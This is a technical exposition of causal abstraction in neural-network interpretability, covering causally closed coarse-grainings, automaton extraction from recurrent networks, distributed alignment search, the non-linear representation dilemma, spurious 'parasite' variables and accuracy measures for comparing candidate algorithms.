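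An inconsistent grouping of states can look exact if we only observe the system. Rosas and colleagues give an example of a chain with four states. From states 1 and 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Call the group {1, 2} A and the group {3, 4} B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs is statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin. But setting the chain to state 1 always gives A next, while setting it to state 2 always gives B, even though both states are in A. The fair-coin model therefore describes the observed sequence correctly but doesn't predict the effects of these interventions.

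Rosas and colleagues call a coarse description *causally closed* if knowing the finer details would not improve predictions of its future. They find that the causally closed groupings of a system's states form a lattice, and they give an example with several nested levels. A walker moves at random around a network with two communities of ten nodes and three communities of twenty, with strong links within communities and weak links between them. Knowing the walker's current node does not help predict which community comes next if its current community is already known. Similarly, knowing which community the walker is in does not help predict the size of the next one if the size of the current one is already known.

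They also describe this family as a sublattice of all groupings, which would mean the ordinary common refinement of two causally closed descriptions is always causally closed. The proof above establishes this for deterministic systems, but it can fail when chance is involved. Suppose two coins are tossed at each step, and a hidden switch, reset at random every time, decides whether they will agree at the next step. Each coin is fair whatever the switch does, so a description of either coin alone is causally closed. A description of both coins is not, because knowing the switch's state would help predict whether they will agree. The least detailed closed description that includes both coins must also include the switch.

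A lattice can also make explanations look more varied than they are. If a system contains two exact copies of one process, describing one copy gives a different grouping from describing the other, but the same computation. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare descriptions by the smallest machine that can predict each one, and count two descriptions as equivalent if their machines match. For groupings of the current state, they show that the machine for a causally closed description is a coarse-graining of the machine for the full system.

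This guarantee does not extend to descriptions that summarise a stretch of time. Suppose a lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button, and at each step someone presses one or neither at random. Past presses do not help to predict the next one, so the smallest machine for the presses has a single state. Whether the lamp is lit depends on the last press, however long ago that was, so the lamp's condition summarises the history of presses. This description is causally closed, since the lamp's future depends only on its present condition and on future presses. But its smallest machine has two states, on and off, which cannot be a coarse-graining of one state. Rosas and colleagues illustrate the limit with a copy of a process, delayed by one step. That example is less convincing when the process is random, because the copy's next value can be predicted from the current state but not from the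 copy alone.

### Finite machines extracted from recurrent networks

Some recurrent networks, which repeatedly update their own activity, can be described exactly with fewer variables. Rosas and colleagues analyse the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which every neuron is either on or off and the connections store a set of patterns. For each stored pattern, they measure how closely the current activity resembles it. The input to each neuron is a sum of these resemblances, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on whether the neuron is on or off in that pattern. The resemblances therefore determine the probability of every next state, so five numbers are enough to calculate these probabilities for a network with a hundred neurons and five patterns. Tracking the resemblance to only one pattern is generally not enough, because every neuron's input depends on all five.

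Trained networks have no such guarantee. Around 1990, several research groups tried to describe recurrent networks as *finite automata*, machines with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. They ran a trained network on many sequences, recorded its hidden states, clustered them into regions, and treated each region as one state of the automaton. Each way of dividing the hidden states into regions is a choice of which ones to merge.

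In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objects that clustering ignores the definition of a state. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input, and hidden states that are close together may not. Kolen's example is a network of three hidden units that outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He starts it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lie on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they have spread across the whole region the network can reach. If an automaton treated the ball as one state, its outputs would appear random, although the network is deterministic.

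One of Kolen's simpler systems shows how the choice of regions affects which machine seems to describe a system. A number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses its whole part if it reaches 1, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Kolen cuts the interval into thirds, A, B and C. A number in A moves to A or B, a number in B moves to C or A, and a number in C moves to B or C. For a typical starting point, the record of regions visited looks like the work of a random machine with three states. With halves instead of thirds, either half can follow either half, and the record looks like coin tosses, which a random machine with one state can produce. Smaller regions only delay the unpredictability, because the gap between two nearby numbers doubles at each step. Numbers that start 0.001 apart are about half the interval apart after nine steps.

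The choice of regions can change the kind of machine as well as its size. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) describe an observer who samples the position of a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals. The observer first divides the circle into two halves and writes r or l for each sample. One turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's. The two runs differ in length by at most one, and their lengths depend on the wheel's speed. To recognise all such records and nothing else, a machine has to remember how many r's it has read, however many there are. No finite automaton can do this, but a machine with a stack can, by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l. Linguists call the languages that such a machine can recognise *context-free*.

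If the observer divides the circle into three regions and writes r, c or l, each turn gives three runs of nearly equal length. One stack is no longer enough, because matching the c's against the r's uses up the count before the l's arrive. The records now form a *context-sensitive* language, which belongs to a more complex class, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen and Pollack call this the observers' paradox and conclude that a physical system's computational complexity is not intrinsic, since it depends partly on how someone measures the system. They anticipate the objection that the wheel's angle and speed together act as a stack, and answer that a stack lets a machine add and remove symbols at will, which the wheel does not.

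Kolen and Pollack's example of a dot moving around a circle is better evidence about measurements than about abstractions. Two dots in the same region can leave it at different times, since one may be about to cross the boundary when the other has just entered. Neither the two-region nor the three-region division is therefore consistent, and neither record describes a machine whose states are the regions. If the observer takes exactly twelve samples per turn, the dot has twelve positions and moves one place at each step, like a counter modulo 12 that always receives 1. The record is six r's and six l's with two regions, or four each of r, c and l with three, and in both cases the smallest machine that produces it has twelve states. The difference in complexity class appears only when the record has to cover many speeds. Kolen and Pollack get this difference from a population of wheels, and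 again from a single system whose speed drifts chaotically.

Kolen concludes that finite automata are the wrong way to understand recurrent networks in general, and that the "researcher's bias" decides whether a system counts as a finite automaton. He makes an exception for engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network, since its dynamics may not matter to them. He also describes two attempts to make the groupings reliable by changing the network instead of the analysis. One group replaced the network's continuous hidden states with discrete ones, and another made the network cluster its states during training.

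Later work has had more success with networks that learn simple languages. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use a technique from grammatical inference, the task of working out a language's rules from examples. State merging starts with many separate states and combines those that appear equivalent. They extracted faithful automata from networks trained on every language in the Tomita benchmark, a set of small languages that finite automata can recognise, and the extraction improved with more data. For these languages the observer has less freedom than in Kolen's examples. All finite automata that accept the same strings reduce to the same smallest automaton, so two researchers who capture a network's answers perfectly will reach the same automaton after removing redundant states. They may still disagree about which regions of the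 hidden space those states correspond to.

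## Changing coordinates before choosing variables

The alignments described so far give each high-level variable its own group of units. That works for the hand-built equality network because its designers chose weights that make p1 and p2 depend only on the first pair. Training does not usually produce this separation. It adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and a layer whose units each mix two variables can lead to the same outputs as a layer that keeps them apart, as long as the next layer's weights undo the mixing. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), networks often spread variables over overlapping directions in activation space, so a variable need not have any set of neurons to itself. Smolensky made a similar proposal in 1986, describing concepts as patterns across many units. To find a variable stored this way, a researcher has to change coordinates before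 grouping them.

### A network that needs a rotation

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a tiny network for logical AND. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units compute h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 is more than 1.8.

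| p, q | h1 | h2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The network's answers are all correct, and the obvious alignment matches h1 with p and h2 with q. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we copy h1 from the source to the base. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the algorithm now has p = 1 and q = 1 and predicts "true". Two of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the accuracy is 93.75%.

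The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates, y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 and y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which equal p and q. If we repeat the swap on y1, the base's coordinates change from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Applying the rotation again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the network outputs "true". All 32 swaps now succeed. This swap replaces one coordinate but changes both units, so no swap of a single unit could reproduce it.

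A *translation* is a reversible change of variables, such as this rotation, so it loses no information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also relies on the fact that translations can be chained with other exact transformations. A researcher can therefore translate a network, find a constructive abstraction of the result, and treat the two steps together as one exact transformation of the original. The algorithm is then an *abstraction-under-translation* of the network. This claim is definite only if the researcher also states which translations are allowed, such as only rotations, all reversible linear maps, or all reversible maps.

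### Distributed alignment search

In the AND network, we could read the right rotation off the weights. In a trained network nobody knows it in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it by training. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to give each high-level variable.
2. Pick a base input and a source input, perform the swap on the algorithm, and record its answer.
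3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the layer's activations by a rotation matrix. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the rest of the network recompute.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's weights do not change.
5. Repeat for many pairs, then report the interchange intervention accuracy.

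In 2023 they applied the method to the task behind the equality circuit, using random vectors as the objects instead of zeros and ones. They trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, including on vectors it had not seen. They then tested three algorithms with different hidden variables. The scores below are for a network with 16 units per layer and an intervention size of 8. Each is the best of three runs, measured on the training data. Chance would give about 50%.

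| Hidden variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 (whether each pair matches) | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| B1 only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Without a rotation, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60% for B1 and B2 in the first layer, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Someone who considered only groups of neurons would have concluded that the network did not follow the equality circuit.

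B1 alone probably scored only 90% because gradient descent did not find a good enough rotation. An exact abstraction remains exact when B2 is dropped, so the rotation that scored 100% for both variables should also have worked for B1. A good rotation can therefore exist even when the score is low.

The method can also test whether a variable can be split into finer ones. Geiger and colleagues took the subspace for B1 and trained a second rotation inside it, looking for a part that held the identity of the first object. It scored about 51%, so they concluded that the network stores the relation without storing the objects there. They found the opposite in BERT, an early transformer language model, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The ninth layer aligned perfectly with an algorithm that has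 two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. But a second rotation split the entailment subspace into one part for each word, with 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore stored the two words, from which the relation can be worked out, although the coarser alignment had made it seem to store the relation itself.

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which answer the equality task at chance. The search's accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They took this test as a check that the search cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. But the result for wide layers means that a search over a wide enough layer can make a network look as if it follows an algorithm it has never learned.

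The search can also fail when the network does the task well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry digit in two versions of one language model doing four-digit arithmetic. The search used a variant that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. The subspaces took up about half of a 4,096-dimensional layer, but on new problems, swapping them gave the exact answer predicted by the carry in only 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The models may have no carry variable, store it in a form that no rotation can isolate, or store it somewhere else.

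### Two circuits that a relabelling makes equivalent

Rotations are a mild kind of translation. The paper that introduced the equality circuit also contains an example of a stranger one. Consider a second circuit with the same inputs and output but different hidden variables:

- D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is 1 if the relation within the first pair matches the relation within the second, and 0 otherwise. It is computed in a single step from all four inputs.
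- C copies D2.

We call this the *one-step circuit*. D1 has no outgoing connections, so fixing it at 0 or 1 never changes the output. In the equality circuit, B1 also records whether A1 equals A2, but B1 does affect the output.

Now relabel the one-step circuit's states. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2, and 0 otherwise. The four possible states correspond one to one:

| D1, D2 | B1, B2 |
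|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The relabelling is reversible, since D2 is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. On every input, the new B2 records whether A3 equals A4. For example, if the first pair matches, D2 is 1 only when the second pair matches too. C copies D2, so C is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, and the relabelled variables follow the rules of the equality circuit.

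Setting B1 to 0 in the equality circuit is equivalent to changing two rules in the one-step circuit. The first change fixes D1 at 0. The second replaces the rule for D2 with "1 if A3 differs from A4, and 0 otherwise", because D2 must be 1 when B1 equals B2, and with B1 set to 0 that happens when B2 is 0. Setting B1 leaves the rule for B2 alone, so B2 is still 0 when A3 differs from A4.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the one-step circuit has D1 = 1, D2 = 0 and C = 0. Setting D1 alone to 0 leaves C at 0. The two-part operation also sets D2 to 1, because A3 differs from A4, and C becomes 1. Setting B1 to 0 in the equality circuit gives the same result, because B1 and B2 are then both 0. The matching operation on D1 and D2 also depends on what else has been changed. If B2 is already fixed at 0, setting B1 to 0 means fixing D1 at 0 and D2 at 1, whatever the inputs are.

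B1 and D1 have the same value in every state, yet changing one affects the output and changing the other does not, because we hold D2 fixed when we change D1 and B2 fixed when we change B1. We therefore can't say what would happen if the network represented the first pair as different until we specify which other variable to hold fixed.

Interchange interventions cannot distinguish the two circuits once we allow this relabelling. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), where D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, and the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), where both are 0. In the new labels, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Copying B2 from the source gives (1, 1), which translates back to D1 = 1 and D2 = 1, so C is 1, as the equality circuit predicts. The other 511 swaps also match its predictions. A rotation of D1 and D2 cannot produce the new labels, because the rule for B2 compares two values and is not linear.

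### Matching any network to any algorithm

If every reversible map is allowed, the freedom is almost total. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction-under-translation of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. All texts and all digital images satisfy this.
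2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

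The result covers only interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof constructs the translation in two stages. Suppose that a layer has two coordinates, and that the translation maps input 3 to (3.1, 3.2) and input 8 to (8.1, 8.2). Each coordinate alone identifies the whole input, so either one determines the value of any high-level variable. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.

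Suppose we now copy the first coordinate from input 8 into the run on input 3, which gives (8.1, 3.2). No input produces this pair, so we can still choose which activation pattern the translation assigns to it. We can tell from the pair that the source was 8 and the base was 3, so we look up what the algorithm outputs after that swap and choose a pattern that makes the network give the same output. There are always enough unused patterns, because a pattern can be changed slightly without changing the output. The proof repeats this construction for each layer. The translation therefore contains the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

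Sutter and colleagues tested how far this goes with maps that a computer can learn. On the equality task, they compared three kinds, which rest on different assumptions about how networks store information. Using neurons as they are assumes that single neurons carry meaning, rotations assume that variables lie along straight directions, and reversible neural networks assume neither. With rotations, the accuracy for the equality circuit dropped sharply in the third layer, whereas in 2023 it had already dropped in the second. With reversible networks, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the earlier finding that the variables sit in the first layer depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps also scored above 80% on a network with random weights. But no map did better than about 50% for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect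 that their maps were too small, because the activations seem to contain the information.

The language-model experiments used a task in which a text introduces two people, says that one of them gives something away, and stops just before the name of the recipient. The algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. The experiments covered Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest, at 160 and 410 million, had learned the task. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy at every size when the weights were still random. The theorem does not cover this result, because a random network does not solve the task and so fails the fifth condition. The maps can succeed anyway because a swap usually creates a state that no input produces, and the map can send that state to an activation that makes the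 network give the right answer, even if the network handles ordinary inputs badly.

The power of the map also changed how training appeared to progress. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With a map eight layers deep, accuracy was almost perfect from the start of training. With maps of one or two layers, it became perfect only later, and with rotations it came close only in the fully trained model, roughly tracking the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the rotations look more trustworthy, but say they can't formally justify preferring them. Without restrictions on the map, every algorithm passes, but restricting it means assuming how the network stores information, which is part of what the researcher wanted to find out.

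### Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use

Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the general theorem, but it is not a complete defence. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions into a variable that passes the swap test. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and pushing the activations along the other changes the output.

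As a simplified example, suppose that a model adds two-digit numbers. One direction, g, is 1 when the last digits carry and 0 when they do not, but no later part of the model uses it. Another direction, s, is normally 0, and each unit added to it raises the answer by ten. Define new coordinates u = g and v = s − g, which is a reversible linear map because s = u + v. Take 27 + 64 as the base, where the digits carry, and 18 + 11 as the source, where they do not. Copying u from the source changes it from 1 to 0 while v stays at −1, so s becomes −1 and the answer drops from 91 to 81. An algorithm with a carry variable predicts the same result, and its predictions also match for every other swap, even though the model never uses g to compute anything.

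They found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8b, which solves more than 99% of such sums. A rotation alone could not locate a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. When they deleted those two dimensions from the layer, the model solved 98.8% of the sums, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%. As they note, models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not rely on those two dimensions. The same carry direction could also be linked to changes other than ten, which no algorithm for addition would predict.

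In Pythia-1b, the method even found a linear map that connected the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the next verb is singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps exist whenever one direction separates the groups of inputs clearly enough and another changes the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also suggest comparing the two directions to detect spurious variables. The directions line up for a variable that the model uses, such as the subject's grammatical number, but were at right angles for the spurious ones.

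The one-step circuit has a similar structure. D1 separates the inputs but has no effect, D2 drives the output, and the relabelling combines them into B1, which seems to do both.

### Control without prediction

Philosophers raised the same difficulty before anyone applied it to trained networks. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. For example, we can label the successive physical states of a rock as the successive steps of a program. Chalmers replied that a real implementation would also have behaved correctly in situations that did not occur, and that the parts of the computational state must correspond to parts of the system. This reply is harder to use against the 2025 theorem, because the theorem's mapping gives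 the right results under interventions and assigns separate coordinates to separate variables.

The researchers who introduced the equality circuit accept this consequence. They hold that a network implements an algorithm whenever the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the network, however contrived the translation. Such a translation still gives control over the network, since it lets someone set the algorithm's variables one at a time and obtain the outputs that the algorithm predicts. But it may lack explanatory value, because people usually want to know what a system will do on inputs they have not tried or after further training, rather than only on a fixed list of inputs.

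The one-step circuit illustrates the objection. Its B2 comes from comparing D1 with D2, and D2 is already the circuit's answer. The relabelling therefore uses the answer to work out whether the second pair matches, the reverse of the order in the equality circuit. Suppose that the circuit meets a new kind of object in the second pair and gets the answer wrong. Under the relabelling, we would conclude that it had misjudged the second pair, and if the answer had been right, we would have concluded the opposite. Because the relabelling fits either outcome, it could not have predicted which one would occur. If a system really computes B2 first, then knowing that it can compare the new objects is a reason to expect the right answer.

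Some experimental evidence supports using new inputs to separate the two cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names in the gift-giving task and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low, although the same kind of map had done perfectly on familiar names. A routine held-out test set would not have been enough to expose the problem, because their maps did generalise to new examples of the same sort as the training data, even in networks with random weights.

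Later work adds other safeguards. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) restricts the search to linear subspaces and reports only how much a learned subspace outperforms a random one. It also tests predictions that a merely flexible fit wouldn't be expected to satisfy, such as that a subspace found with one type of example will still work on another.

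## Testing rival sets of variables on one network

If researchers allow only rotations when they match activations to variables, many algorithms fail the swap test, so researchers can use it to compare several candidate algorithms on the same network. In the studies below, the candidates give the same answers on every input and differ only in their intermediate results.

### Four algorithms for a price question

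Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made this comparison on Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to answer "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices. If the prices were $1.30 and $8.55, for example, the right answer was "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that are always right, and tested them with the variant of distributed alignment search that learns the size of each subspace.

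| Hidden variables | How the algorithm reaches its answer | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | Checks the upper price in the last step | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | "Yes" if both are true | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the bracket | "Yes" if the amount is within half the bracket's width of the midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
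| The bracket (both prices together) | "Yes" if the amount falls inside it | 72% | about 60% |

Alpaca's mistakes limit these scores to roughly 85%, although a swap occasionally corrects a mistake and raises a score. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the amount against the two prices. An alignment trained on a bracket of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars also carried over to a new one, scoring 95% on 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. As a control, the researchers searched the first layer of a model with random weights and got scores of up to 69%, but these fell to zero when they changed the prompts.

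The two successful algorithms are nested, since dropping the second variable from the two-price algorithm gives the one-price algorithm. The one-price algorithm's higher score is not a reason to prefer it, because it makes fewer predictions and it is easier to find a subspace for one variable than for two at once. Wu and colleagues call the one-price algorithm "sub-optimal" because it represents only one of the two checks. They also say that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

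The two low scores are hard to interpret. Alpaca must have access to the bracket somewhere, or it could not answer. If we replaced the bracket's tokens at the input layer with those from another prompt, we would be asking a different question, and the bracket algorithm would score about as well as Alpaca does on the task. But the search covered only positions from the amount onwards, one at a time. The 72% therefore counts against the bracket being stored as a unit at one of those positions, but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. The 72% is also about halfway between the random baseline of 60% and the ceiling of 85%, and it is unclear what a halfway score means.

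### What an intermediate score means

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the exact definition to models that are only roughly right. The researcher chooses a distance between states of the high-level model. For each input and permitted intervention, the researcher can intervene and then translate, or translate and then intervene. The error is the distance between the two high-level states that result. The high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if the largest error is at most α. If α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

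The largest error can be too strict a measure, because some interventions are very unlikely. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's average temperature to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could achieve this, but a heater with a fan will not heat a room that way. They therefore also define measures that weight inputs and interventions by their probability. One is the average error over inputs for the worst intervention. Another is the probability that the error exceeds some size, which suits people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

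These measures can differ greatly for the same explanation. On the hand-built equality network, the algorithm with D as its only hidden variable passed 224 of 256 swaps when we aligned D with two second-layer units. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, the results are:

| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 |
| Average over inputs, for the worst source | 0.25 |
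| Average over all inputs and sources | 0.125 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the last figure, or 87.5%. All 32 failures come from a single kind of swap, which fails every time, so the explanation is wrong about that kind of swap rather than slightly wrong everywhere.

The average also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping only the 256 most variable of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original on 99% of tests. With a 50% chance, they agreed on 69%. Neither figure is the true accuracy, because each is an average over a different mix of interventions.

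Sampling adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 random swaps, the simplest bound Asiaee uses gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.3 percentage points, which is wider than the gap between Alpaca's two best algorithms. Asiaee also offers tighter bounds and warns that picking the best of many scores inflates the result unless the researcher corrects for it. The Alpaca scores are the best across layers, positions and three training runs.

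### Different variables for different inputs

A partly successful algorithm may describe the network well on some inputs and badly on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore combine several rival algorithms into one explanation. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They then tested seven algorithms, each with one hidden variable: X, Y, Z, X + Y, Y + Z, X + Z or the total.

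For example, take X + Y as the variable, (4, 2, 8) as the base and (3, 9, 7) as the source. Replacing the base's value of 6 with the source's value of 12 makes the algorithm predict 12 + 8 = 20. Each layer was searched for a 256-dimensional subspace that would make the network give the same answer when the subspace's value was copied from the source run into the base run.

Up to layer 4, the search could locate X, Y and Z separately, but by layer 11 it could locate only the total. In the layers between, X + Y and Z scored higher than the other partial variables, though neither was perfect. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that X + Y did better than Y + Z because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. When it processes Y, it has access to X but not Z.

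The total scored 100% in every layer, but they call this algorithm *trivial* because it leaves out the intermediate steps. A high score for X + Y is evidence of addition only in layers where X and Y no longer pass when tested individually. Otherwise, the subspace may store X and Y separately, as BERT's entailment subspace stored the two words.

A *combined model* assigns each input to one algorithm. The network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, for example, and add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6. Pîslar and colleagues let the swap results determine the assignment:

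1. For each non-trivial algorithm, take every pair of inputs and swap in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both swaps match the prediction, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Choose the accuracy that every algorithm must reach on its own inputs, such as 95%.
3. For each algorithm, build a set of inputs, starting with those that have the highest scores. Add inputs as long as the average score within the set stays at or above the required accuracy.
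4. Assign the largest set to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the remaining algorithms.
5. Assign whatever is left to the trivial algorithm.

The *strength* of an explanation is the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers. Strength trades off against accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm guarantees perfect accuracy but zero strength, while assigning every input to X + Y gives maximum strength but produces errors. In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%.

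The second task was to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. One method works out the inside of the brackets first. Another uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns this example into "X or not Y". Both methods always give the same answer, but swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base is "(true and true)" and the source is "not (true and true)". In the first method, the variable for X after applying its own operator is true in both, so swapping in the source value leaves the answer true. In the second, the corresponding variable also includes the outer "not", so it is false in the source. Swapping in that value gives "false and true", which is false.

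In layer 10, no single variable explained more than half of the 64 inputs with perfect accuracy. Combining the first method's variable with X, or with X's operator, raised the share to 75%. Combining the De Morgan variable with X's operator raised it to 88%.

These figures need a baseline, because a subspace that the network never uses could also reach 50% and 75%. The first method's variable is true for 32 of the 64 inputs. Swapping an unused subspace between any two of these 32 doesn't change the network's answer. The algorithm also predicts no change, because the variable has the same value in both, so every swap succeeds. Of the other 32 inputs, X is true in 16, and the same argument applies to them if we use X as the variable. Together, these groups contain 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%. An unused subspace could not reach 88%, so that result is better evidence. This problem affects the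 addition task less, because at most 100 of its 1,000 inputs share a value of X or of X + Y.

The definition of strength has a separate weakness. It counts an input as explained whether its algorithm describes the network as having computed X + Y or only as still storing X, though the second description is much less informative.

### Finding the missing variable

*Bucketing the Good Apples* also sorts inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, but uses the failures to improve the algorithm. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true or false with equal probability. A search for a subspace representing the final answer found an early one that scored about 78%. When they grouped the inputs, "P and Q" was false for almost every input in one group and true for every input in the other. Swaps within a group nearly always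 succeeded, while swaps between the groups often failed.

A subspace that stores only R would give a similar score. If the base and the source agree on "P and Q", which happens in 62.5% of pairs, copying R always gives the predicted answer. If they disagree, it gives that answer half the time. The expected score is therefore 62.5% + 18.75% = 81.25%, close to the measured 78%.

The researchers added "P and Q" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and found P and Q themselves. They concluded that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" rather than the equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)". Finding "P and Q" supports that conclusion, but a network could in principle compute both versions, so searching for "P or R" and "Q or R" would be a more direct test.

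Their other two cases show why it matters which inputs a group contains. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, but they worked well when the answer was in one of the first three statements or the last. A rule based on those positions reached 90% accuracy on new inputs. The group contains four different positions, so a successful swap between them has to change the model's answer, and swapping an unused subspace cannot do that.

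In the other case, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for a variable representing the language spoken in a city. The variable scored only 14% overall, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping between two cities that share a language should not change the answer, so an unused subspace would pass this test too. They conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

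### Explanations known to be right or wrong

None of these studies has an independent record of what the network does, so nobody can check whether the score picked the right algorithm. The benchmark from Méloux and colleagues includes such a record for each of its ten systems. Besides the gas and the microprocessor (a MOS 6502 from the 1970s), these include predators and prey, heat flow, a gene network, logic circuits and a small transformer built from a known program. Each system also comes with deliberately broken explanations. Méloux and colleagues required a good measure to give the correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and the broken ones an error of at least 0.15.

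The measures they tested fall into four types. Some compare outputs, some compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, some check whether the explanation's variables can be read from the system's internal states, and some compare the effects of interventions. Only measures of the last type separated good explanations from bad ones reliably. The best performer, which also caught all six broken explanations in the controlled experiments described earlier, was their own *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE):

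CAE = average of D( E(τ(u), ν), τ(M(u, μ)) )

Here M is the system, E is the explanation and τ translates from the system's terms to the explanation's. The average is over random inputs u, random interventions ν on the explanation, and random interventions μ on the system that correspond to ν. D measures the distance between the two results. An error of 0 means the two results agreed in every case tested.

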